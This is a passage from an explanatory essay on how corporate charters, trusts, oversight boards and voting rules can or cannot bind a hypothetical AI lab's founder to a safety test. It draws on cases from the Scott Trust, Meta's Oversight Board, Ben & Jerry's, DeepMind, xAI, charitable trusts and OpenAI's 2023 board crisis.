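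This is better evidence than Patagonia's, because the leaders had a strong financial reason to change the structure, and it survived. But the partnership never put a formal proposal to the council, and its finances improved, so it is hard to say how much the trust contributed. The partners were also defending their own ownership and bonuses. A trust for humanity would have no group inside the company with votes and a personal reason to use them.

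### The Scott Trust sells the *Observer*

In 1936, John Scott gave his family's newspaper business, which included what is now the *Guardian*, to the Scott Trust. He wanted to keep death duties and future owners from threatening the paper's independence. The trust's main purpose was to secure the *Guardian*'s financial and editorial independence "in perpetuity", but English law limits how long most private trusts can last. In 2008, the trustees replaced the trust with a company, Scott Trust Limited, which has the same purpose in its constitution and cannot pay dividends.

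The new form solved the problem of duration but was somewhat less rigid. English company law normally lets members with three-quarters of the votes change a company's constitution, although a company can make particular clauses harder to change. The Scott Trust's directors, who include a journalist from the staff, also choose their own successors, so the purpose depends heavily on whom they pick.

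In September 2024, the *Guardian*'s publisher announced that it was negotiating to sell the *Observer*, the Sunday newspaper it had owned since 1993, to Tortoise Media, a much smaller company. Journalists at both papers objected that Tortoise might not have enough money to sustain the *Observer*, and went on strike for two days from 4 December. On 6 December, the Scott Trust approved the sale in principle. The journalists held a second strike the following week, but the sale went through in April 2025. The trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise.

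The trust had the power to stop the sale but chose not to. The staff went on strike, but they had no vote and could only try to persuade it. Many of them felt that the trust had betrayed its values, but its stated purpose was to protect the *Guardian*, and the directors could reasonably argue that the *Guardian* would be stronger without a second newspaper to support. Critics could reply that the trust, with an endowment of about £1.3 billion, was under no pressure to sell. As at Hershey, the overseers followed the written purpose more closely than the wider one people had come to expect, but this time no public official stepped in to stop them.

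### Meta changes its rules without the Oversight Board

Unlike Patagonia's trust, Meta's Oversight Board has faced a founder who changed his mind. Facebook, as Meta was then called, created a trust for the board in October 2019 and gave it $130 million. The trust owns a company that employs the board's staff and pays the board's members. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust also reviews the budget and formally appoints and removes members. The trust and its company therefore sit between Meta and the people who judge its decisions.

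The trust separates the Oversight Board from Meta less than it appears to. Under the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2025) publishes, Meta cannot revoke the trust or take back its money, but it has no general obligation to add more. Meta appoints the three to six individual trustees and picks their chair, and the trust's terms cannot change without Meta's consent.

Meta can make a trustee resign without giving a reason during the last six months of a term. It can also do so at the start of a second or later term, during a period it appears to have extended from six months to twelve in December 2025. Later terms last three years, so a trustee serving one is safe from dismissal without cause for only the middle 18 months. Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if someone has filed a formal complaint with the police accusing that trustee of certain kinds of misconduct, even if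 the accusation is unproven.

Meta can permanently give up any of these powers in writing at any time, so a founder who wanted to bind himself more tightly could do so in a day.

The board itself has limited power over Meta. Meta has committed to following the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to consider and answer the board's policy recommendations. In June 2023, the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

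On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. He said the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Critics thought he was courting the incoming president, Donald Trump. Meta did not need approval from the board or the trustees for any of these changes, and it did not ask for the board's opinion first.

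In April, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and recommended that it assess their effects on human rights. The same day, it ordered Meta to remove three posts about the 2024 riots in Britain. The board could overrule Meta on those posts, but Meta had already rewritten the rules for millions of others. If the invented founder set up a similar body to review her lab's releases, it could block a model that failed the safety test, but she could then change the test.

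## Mission clauses in charters and sale agreements

The founder of the invented lab could put her promise in the charter by making the lab a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop AI safely. OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are PBCs. Founders who sell their company can also get the buyer to promise to protect its mission, as the founders of Ben & Jerry's and the AI lab DeepMind did.

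### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code doesn't rank the three or set a minimum for any of them. A board can therefore give up a great deal of profit for safety, or the reverse, as long as it has considered both.

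The law protects the directors in either case. They have done their duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares counts as a conflict only if it would also be one at an ordinary company. If each of the lab's directors held $50 million in shares, and releasing the next model might double their value, the directors could read a careful memo on the safety test, vote to weaken it, and probably satisfy a court. Unless the charter provides otherwise, balancing the interests badly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so they are unlikely to owe damages.

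A 2026 case shows how much freedom this gives a board. MPower Financing, a PBC, was about to miss a deadline set by its lenders. Two of the lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered new money on terms that could raise their combined stake to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted after a limited search for alternatives, and other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company usually have to seek the best price for shareholders. According to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026), the court dismissed the case, holding that this rule does not apply to PBCs because it conflicts with the duty to balance. The lab's directors could rely on the same reasoning to turn down a rich buyer who planned to scrap the safety test. But the shareholders complained only about money and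 did not ask the court to consider whether the deal was good for the students MPower lends to.

The public cannot sue over the balance the directors strike, and the stake shareholders need to sue depends on whether the company is listed. At a lab worth $100 billion, they would need shares worth $2 billion before it listed and $2 million afterwards. Listing would let many more people sue, including some employees, though they would still have to show that the directors were conflicted, uninformed or plainly unreasonable.

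The founder could also drop the PBC status altogether. Until 2020, this required the approval of two-thirds of a Delaware PBC's voting stock. Lawmakers then repealed the special voting requirements for both becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one, mainly to make it easier for ordinary companies to convert. A simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more, so the founder could use her 60% of the votes to abolish the lab's duty to consider safety.

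She would find this harder in Nevada, which calls such companies benefit corporations. The table compares Delaware's rules with those in the *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to drop the status | Majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more | Two-thirds of every class, including shares that normally have no vote |
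| Who can sue over the mission | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million worth in a listed company if less | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class, owners of 5% of its parent, and anyone its charter or bylaws name |
| Reports on the public benefit | To shareholders, at least every two years | To shareholders every year, and on the company's website if it has one |

Nevada's rules usefully allow a founder to name an outside safety organisation in the charter and give it the right to sue. She can also have the company declare that a particular public benefit takes priority, whereas Delaware's law requires only that the benefit be balanced against other interests. The two-thirds vote needed to drop benefit corporation status offers limited protection. It gives investors a veto, but those who want the next model released would gladly help her drop the status.

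### Craigslist's founders and the limits of an ordinary company

Before Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, founders who wanted to put something ahead of profit had to do it in an ordinary company. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the best-known case of founders who tried to make such a policy permanent. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, published most ads free and made little effort to earn more. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together owned about 71% of the company. eBay bought the rest in 2004 and launched a rival site in the United States in 2007.

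In January 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to take three measures against eBay. They staggered the directors' terms, which stopped eBay from electing a director with its own votes. They offered one new share for every five held to any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy their shares. The two men accepted and eBay refused, so eBay's stake fell from 28.4% to 24.9%. They also adopted a poison pill, which would let the other shareholders buy many new shares cheaply if an outsider bought a large stake. They testified that they wanted it to protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths, when eBay might try to buy their shares from their heirs.

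eBay sued as a minority shareholder. The judge, William Chandler, cancelled the poison pill and the new shares but allowed the staggered terms. He accepted that the two men sincerely did not want Craigslist to maximise profits. However, they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, so as directors they could not use a poison pill to defend a policy of deliberately not increasing the company's value for its shareholders.

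Chandler did not order Craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and its owners kept running it as before. They could keep the mission as long as they held the votes, but they couldn't use the poison pill to impose it on future owners. The directors of a PBC would have a better argument against eBay because they could point to a public benefit in the charter, though they would still have to want to defend that benefit.

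### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever's promises to Ben & Jerry's were unusually detailed. Section 6.14 of the 2000 merger agreement gave Ben & Jerry's board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing ingredient standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and could replace the chief executive after consulting the board.

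Independent directors held most of the seats on Ben & Jerry's board and chose their own successors. Unilever promised not to remove any of them unless a majority of them asked it to in writing. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief filed jointly by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company and its independent directors, quotes a Unilever lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, on how long this would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

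For about twenty years the arrangement worked fairly well. According to the brief, the board prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept out genetically modified ones. Open conflict began in 2021, when the board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. A year later, Unilever got around that decision by selling the brand's rights in Israel to the local licensee, Avi Zinger.

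The board had a veto over licensing, so Unilever sold the rights outright, which it said it was entitled to do. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5 to 2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. A judge refused to block the deal, which had already closed, and the two sides settled in December. The sale stood, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay for charitable and human rights work.

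Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board were soon fighting again, this time over what the company could say. The brief alleges that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. The independent directors sued in November 2024. The brief also alleges that in January 2025 Unilever stopped a post about issues such as the minimum wage and abortion because it mentioned Donald Trump. Two months later, Unilever told the board that it intended to replace the chief executive, David Stever, and gave it four days to respond. Unilever denies censoring the company and says that Stever resigned voluntarily. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

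In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent. Magnum had told investors that the brand's special governance would not change. Within days, it amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. According to the brief, the rest had to sign a code of conduct that would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. Magnum also refused to seat a new director, Chris Miller, although its chief executive had called his appointment "excellent news". Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January. The other two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

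The merger agreement restricted Magnum's power to remove directors, so Magnum amended the bylaws to change who could serve as a director. The plaintiffs argue that this amounted to removing directors. Magnum replies that it acted lawfully and mostly wrote down existing requirements.

The directors have had trouble getting a court to rule on their dispute. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of another on 21 August. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The right to sue that Unilever gave two board members in 2000 evidently did not extend to them. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue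 payments they say Unilever missed under the settlement.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and plans to replace its charitable foundation. In Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, the other founder, Ben Cohen, argues that the company appointed the directors improperly and is undermining the mission's independence. A spokesperson replies that the appointments give the company the governance the merger agreement requires. The old foundation, which had received more than $68 million over 24 years, says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum disputes this account.

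Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026), and Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. If the allegation is true, Magnum had a good reason to want a new chair, but that does not explain why nearly every other director had to go. The dispute has not obviously hurt the business. Magnum told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, that the brand's sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter.

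The board lasted far longer than most promises made in a takeover. It was vulnerable because the parent owned all the shares, could rewrite the bylaws, employed the chief executive and funded the foundation. If the hypothetical founder sold her lab on similar terms, forbidding the buyer to remove the overseers would not be enough. She would also need to stop it from changing who is eligible, give every overseer the right to sue, and provide enough money upfront for a long lawsuit.

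### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use and set up an ethics board. The *Economist* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as a person at most tasks) that DeepMind created.

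Neither Google nor DeepMind published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone was following it or who could enforce it. The board appears to have met once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, one idea was a form designed for nonprofits, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. A body made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

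As far as outsiders know, Google could end the talks without breaking a contract. It owned all of DeepMind, and its parent company, Alphabet, provided most of the lab's income and had written off about £1.1 billion of the lab's debts in 2019. The founders could protest or leave, but they would have had far more leverage in January 2014, when they could still refuse to sell. Ben & Jerry's had negotiated its board's powers and membership into its sale agreement, while DeepMind left the hardest questions until after the sale.

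One of the founders, Demis Hassabis, stayed and now runs Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging the lab with its own AI research group. He was one of the two executives who explained why Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but an independent ethics board could have asked him what had changed since 2014.

### xAI drops its status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. That wording is very close to the definition in Nevada's statute and doesn't mention AI or safety. Nevada lets a company assess itself, as long as it uses a standard written by an independent body, although The Decoder reported that an outsider would have to assess xAI's record every year.

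By 9 May 2024, xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI did not announce the change, and it became public only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada's company records. In spring 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law journal article that examined xAI's governance in detail, still described the company as a benefit corporation.

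To give up xAI's status as a benefit corporation, Musk would have needed two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares. Unless he held that many himself, some investors must have agreed, but how they voted is not public. Nevada law lets shareholders who object when a company becomes a benefit corporation require it to buy their shares, but it has no matching provision for those who object when the company gives up the status. xAI made the change at least two weeks before it announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors.

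While xAI was a benefit corporation, a director could sue if it neglected its public benefit, but Fan and Nguyen report that Musk was the only director. Large shareholders could also have sued, though many of them had invested in his other companies too. Nevada requires a benefit corporation to post an annual report on its website, so a missing report would have given the public a reason to check the state's records. Nevada's benefit corporation law does not require a company to tell the public that it has dropped the status.

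## How overseers are chosen and rules are changed

Suppose the founder of the invented lab has set up a board of overseers that can stop her from weakening the safety test. She chose the first members because they shared her fear of unsafe AI. In fifteen years, they may have left or changed their minds, and the test may no longer measure anything useful. She has to decide who will choose their successors and how hard it should be to change the rules.

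Justices of the US Supreme Court are a good test of whether overseers drift, because they serve for life and nobody can cut their pay, which protects them from pressure. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) tracked the justices' ideology from 1937 to 2005. Virtually all of them still moved to the left or the right, and some changed direction more than once. At first, justices mostly voted as the president who appointed them would have expected, but within ten years they did so less reliably. Harry Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he refused to "tinker with the machinery of death" any longer. He maintained that the Court had moved and he had not.

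### Who picks the next overseer

| Who chooses | Drift this resists | Drift this invites |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Overseers moving away from her aims | Her own, since she can pick people who have moved with her |
| The existing overseers | The founder's and the investors' | A slow shift in the members' own circle, which no one can correct |
| An outside body | Any that starts inside the company | Changes in that body's own interests |
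| Employees | Leaders dropping promises the staff value | A shift towards whatever protects jobs and share values |
| A lot among qualified candidates | Capture by one family or faction | Unpredictable changes, as nobody selects for loyalty to the mission |

There is good evidence that leaders benefit from choosing their own overseers. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied listed American companies from 1996 to 2010 and found that directors who had joined after the chief executive took office made up 47% of the board on average. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker. Whether directors met the usual definition of independence made little difference, because the independent directors who held chief executives to account were those who had joined before the chief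 executive took office.

Companies often describe dismissals as resignations, so the researchers had to make the crude assumption that any chief executive who left before the age of 60 was dismissed. But their results mostly held up for companies that new stock exchange rules had forced to add independent directors. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) adds that co-opted boards put up more defences against takeovers. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* also records a kinder interpretation, that sympathetic directors give managers room to innovate. A founder who still runs her company was there before every director, so by this measure her whole board is co-opted.

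If a board appoints its own members, the founder no longer chooses the overseers, but board members tend to appoint people they know. In *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices*, Lynch studied 15 Supreme Court justices appointed by Republican presidents. Seven had links to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. On a scale from about −4.5 (very liberal) to 4.2 (very conservative), these seven moved right by an average of 0.05 points a year, while the others moved left by 0.07. Lynch attributes this to like-minded people pushing one another towards more extreme views. But the sample is small, and the network may also have promoted people who were already likely to move right. If a lab drew all its overseers from one circle of AI safety researchers, they might stay loyal to the mission but come to hold a more extreme version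 of it.

An outside body that chooses overseers can be swayed by whoever funds it, even if it is independent of the institution's management. Lincoln University in Pennsylvania nominated most of the board of the Barnes Foundation, which owns a famous art collection. The university objected when the foundation proposed to move the collection and reduce Lincoln's role. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reports that the state's governor then promised more funding to Lincoln, which depended on the state for money, and the university dropped its opposition.

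Employees know the company better than any outsider, and at John Lewis their elected council helped keep out an outside investor. The staff who helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 were just as effective, but they were acting against the overseers.

Choosing by lot is the least familiar method today, though classical Athens and medieval Venice both used it. Until the end of the 17th century, powerful families corrupted appointments at the University of Basel. Under a 1718 law, whenever more than three candidates qualified, the professors were split into three groups by lot. Each group chose a candidate by secret ballot, and another lot decided among the three. In *How to prevent leadership hubris*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested a similar procedure in a laboratory, measuring how much leaders enriched themselves at their group's expense. Overconfident leaders abused their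 power less when chance played a part in their selection than when they were chosen on merit alone.

When overseers are chosen by lot from shortlists, a founder can still gain control of the board by influencing who is on the lists. Suppose each seat on a five-seat board is filled by a random draw from its own list of three names. If the founder can get one ally onto each list, she has about a 21% chance of ending up with a majority. If she can get two allies onto each list, her chance rises to about 79%.

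### Terms, pay and dismissal

The Supreme Court evidence suggests that an overseer's term should be shorter than ten years. But if someone can renew the term, the overseer has a reason to please that person as it nears its end. A single term of seven or eight years avoids both problems. The founder should also set any term limit at the start and forbid shortening the terms of serving overseers. Magnum, for example, removed three of Ben & Jerry's directors with a new limit that counted the years they had already served.

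Staggered terms slow down a takeover of the board. If five overseers serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, someone who gains control of appointments needs three years to get a majority. It would take just as long to correct a board that had already drifted.

A salary is less likely than shares to sway an overseer, but a salary fixed in the founding documents loses value to inflation. Albert Barnes, who created the Barnes Foundation, set staff salaries in its deed. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006), they had become inadequate by 1971, and the foundation needed a court's approval to raise them. A founder could link overseers' pay to inflation and draw it from a fund the company does not control. The same fund could pay for the overseers' own staff and technical advisers, so that overseers don't have to rely on the company's executives for information.

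Many institutions protect overseers by allowing dismissal only "for cause", meaning for serious faults such as neglect of duty. American law protected members of the Federal Trade Commission this way, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1935. In June 2026, the Court overturned that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection too.

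The ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not affect a clause in a company's charter, but the dispute shows how such a clause can fail. President Trump dismissed the officials first and left them to sue. Lower courts reinstated two of them, and the Supreme Court suspended those orders while the cases continued. A founder could prevent this by requiring that an overseer stay in office until an independent tribunal has ruled. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whom Trump had also tried to dismiss. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), this was because the administration had not let her argue her case. A charter should therefore specify what counts as cause, who decides, and how the overseer can reply.

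The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which bar a body from acting when too few members are present. At the lab, the founder could use such a rule to disable the overseers by leaving seats empty. To prevent this, the charter would need to bar the lab from releasing a model or changing the test until the board has a quorum again.

### How many people have to agree

If a change needs a fraction *t* of the votes, any bloc with more than 1 − *t* can stop it. If the lab required two-thirds of the votes to change its safety test, the founder could not weaken the test with her 60% alone, but an investor with 35%, just over a third, could stop her from making it stricter.

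She could also require consent from separate bodies, such as the lab's directors, a trust and an outside safety institute. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of having drifted, would approve a harmful change only if it had drifted, and has a 20% chance of wrongly blocking a good change. If the three err independently, the results are as follows.

| Consent needed from | Harmful change passes | Good change passes |
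|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 80% |
| Both of two | 4% | 64% |
| All three | 0.8% | 51% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 90% |

Requiring all three consents makes a harmful change very unlikely, but it also blocks nearly half of the good ones. A founder might accept that for changes that loosen the safety test, but require only one consent for changes that tighten it. Someone would then have to decide which changes count as loosening, and Anthropic's revisions to its safety policy show that a single new version can loosen some rules and tighten others.

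Overseers are unlikely to drift independently. If the three bodies always drift together, a harmful change passes 20% of the time, and the second and third consents add no protection. Even a modest connection matters. Suppose that in a quarter of cases something makes all three move together, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that all three have drifted is then

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.056,

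or 5.6%, seven times the figure for independent bodies. Adding a fourth body with the same connection would reduce it only to 5.1%.

Overseers' values could drift in the same direction because the same person chose them, they belong to the same network, or they rely on the same briefings from the company. Under competitive pressure, they can also all become convinced at once that the company can't maintain safety and still compete. A founder would therefore gain more by choosing the members of the three bodies in different ways than by adding a fourth body.

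### The Buck Trust, where a court refused

If a founder dies without giving anyone the power to change the purpose she set, the decision falls to the courts. Under the doctrine of cy-près, a court can redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible, impracticable or illegal and the donor had a broader charitable intention. Under the doctrine of deviation, a court can change the rules for running a trust if unforeseen circumstances would otherwise defeat the trust's purpose. Cy-près applies to charities, so a lab that uses a non-charitable purpose trust should write its own procedure for changing the purpose.

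Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the county's needy and support other charitable work there. Her main asset was a block of oil company shares, which the tax authorities valued at about $12 million. In 1979 Shell bought them for $253 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, served five counties. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation recalls having to give far more to Marin, the richest of the five, than to the other four combined.

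According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), the foundation's rules let its distribution committee change a donor's purpose only by unanimous vote. In January 1984, four members voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The four were 57% of the committee but exactly two-thirds of those who voted, so a two-thirds rule would have allowed the change only if it ignored abstentions. The unanimity rule blocked the change, but the committee didn't need a unanimous vote to ask a court to make it, so the majority did that instead. Anthropic's "kill switch" similarly provides a way around its trustees.

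The foundation argued that spending everything in Marin was inefficient when other counties needed the money more, not that Marin had run out of good causes. To support this, its staff had to testify against grants they had praised for years, and the charities that had received them were furious. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation gave up and resigned as trustee. In August 1986 the judge, Homer Thompson, ruled that cy-près did not apply. The trust paid the lawyers more than $12 million, and the new Marin Community Foundation took over its grants in January 1987.

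John Simon, a Yale professor, argued that Buck had not known how large her gift would be and might have wanted to share the unexpected wealth with neighbouring counties. Her friend and lawyer, John Cook, insisted that she would have kept the gift in Marin however large it was, and Thompson agreed. The foundation also knew what the shares were worth when it accepted the trust.

The overseers' positions shifted during the dispute. California's attorney general first suggested that Marin might one day have more charity than it could use, but later opposed changing the donor's rule. The membership of the foundation's committee had also changed considerably by the time the foundation settled. Dale thinks this turnover may have contributed to the foundation giving up, which in this case helped preserve the rule.

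### The Barnes Foundation, where a court agreed

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. In 1922 he created a foundation in a suburb of Philadelphia to teach people to appreciate art. He required the paintings to stay exactly as they were when he died. He also required conservative investments, and the endowment shrank in the decades after his death in 1951. Lawsuits used up much of what was left.

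In 2002 the trustees asked a court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia. Three charities, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, had offered to help raise $150 million if the foundation moved and expanded its board from five members to fifteen. According to Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, Judge Stanley Ott allowed the larger board as an administrative change but wanted proof that the move was the "least drastic" solution. He accepted that it was in December 2004, after concluding that selling land and stored art would not raise enough money.

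Goldman supported moving the collection but criticises how the court reached its decision. Because trustees are supposed to speak for the dead founder, often nobody argues against them. Pennsylvania's attorney general was the only party who could have demanded information about the alternatives, but he supported the trustees. Ott complained that the attorney general's office "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. Lincoln University had withdrawn its objection by then, which left three art students, whom Ott let advise the court but not appeal. They and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million.

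Critics see the move as a betrayal. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* says the move seemed likely to hand control to the Philadelphia art establishment, which Barnes had hated. Ott himself observed that the foundation had recently and vehemently denied that it would ever seek to move. The new gallery opened in 2012 with a replica of the old rooms. In July 2023, a court let the foundation lend some paintings and temporarily rehang others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023). ArtsJournal (2023) called this another step down a "treacherous road".

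Defenders can reply that Barnes wanted to educate people, which a bankrupt foundation could not do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* (2010) notes that his own restrictions made some of the financial trouble inevitable. This is a strong argument for dropping the investment rule but a weaker one for moving the paintings, because the foundation might not have needed to move if it had been free to invest differently fifty years earlier.

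The two courts applied different doctrines, but the facts also differed. The Barnes Foundation was running out of money, while the Buck Trust had plenty and could easily continue as its donor had asked. The Buck petition also faced determined opponents, including the county, the attorney general and Buck's own lawyer. A lab's founder can't control whether her trust runs short of money, but she can appoint someone to argue against changes to the safety test and set aside enough money to pay that person.

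### The Ford Foundation moves away from the Fords

The trustees of the Ford Foundation could change its direction without a court's permission. Henry Ford and his son Edsel created the foundation in 1936, and Fleishman (2018) writes in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* that they left no concrete statement of what they wanted it to do. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became its president in 1943. He appointed the committee that wrote its mission, and he helped recruit trustees from outside the family. In 1973 he said, "we lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board".

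Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. In his resignation letter, quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that many professionals in philanthropy seemed to have forgotten this. His objections included its funding of public interest law firms. No member of the family sat on the board again until his grandson, Henry Ford III, joined in 2019.

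Many conservative donors saw the resignation as proof that a foundation's staff and trustees will eventually turn against the beliefs of the people who paid for it. Fleishman replies that they could not have betrayed the founders' intentions, because the founders never wrote any down. He adds that Henry Ford II had shaped the foundation himself and remained proud of much of its work. Fleishman's answer to the charge of betrayal is persuasive, but it should still worry a founder, because her successors can do almost anything without violating her stated purpose if it is broad enough. In 2015, the foundation's president, Darren Walker, quoted the phrase "creature of capitalism" to support a new focus on inequality.

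John Olin, who made his money in chemicals and munitions, took Ford's resignation as a warning. He told the trustees of his own foundation to spend everything within their working lifetimes, and it made its last grants in 2005. This gave the trustees little time to drift from his values and left no successors who could do so. A lab's founder could also close her trust after twenty years, but the lab would then continue without an overseer, perhaps just as its models became most dangerous.

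## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had agreed to leave. Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and OpenAI. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

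### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes. OpenAI capped their returns, at up to 100 times the investment for the first outside investors, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the caps. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it might never make a profit. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board, though it had invested $13 billion according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023).

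By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work there and held no shares in it. The directors chose their own successors, so neither investors nor staff could dismiss them.

Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced them. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition (testimony under oath before a trial) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures gave him that majority, but with six directors, dismissing Altman took four votes, and only four were available.

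### Five days in November

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day, OpenAI (2023) published the board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day.

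Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning of the dismissal. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he testified that he could not get clear reasons for it from the directors and feared OpenAI's staff would leave en masse. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours Microsoft had a plan to take in OpenAI's executives and many of its employees.

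Over the weekend, the directors discussed Altman's return with him. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended almost at once. On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

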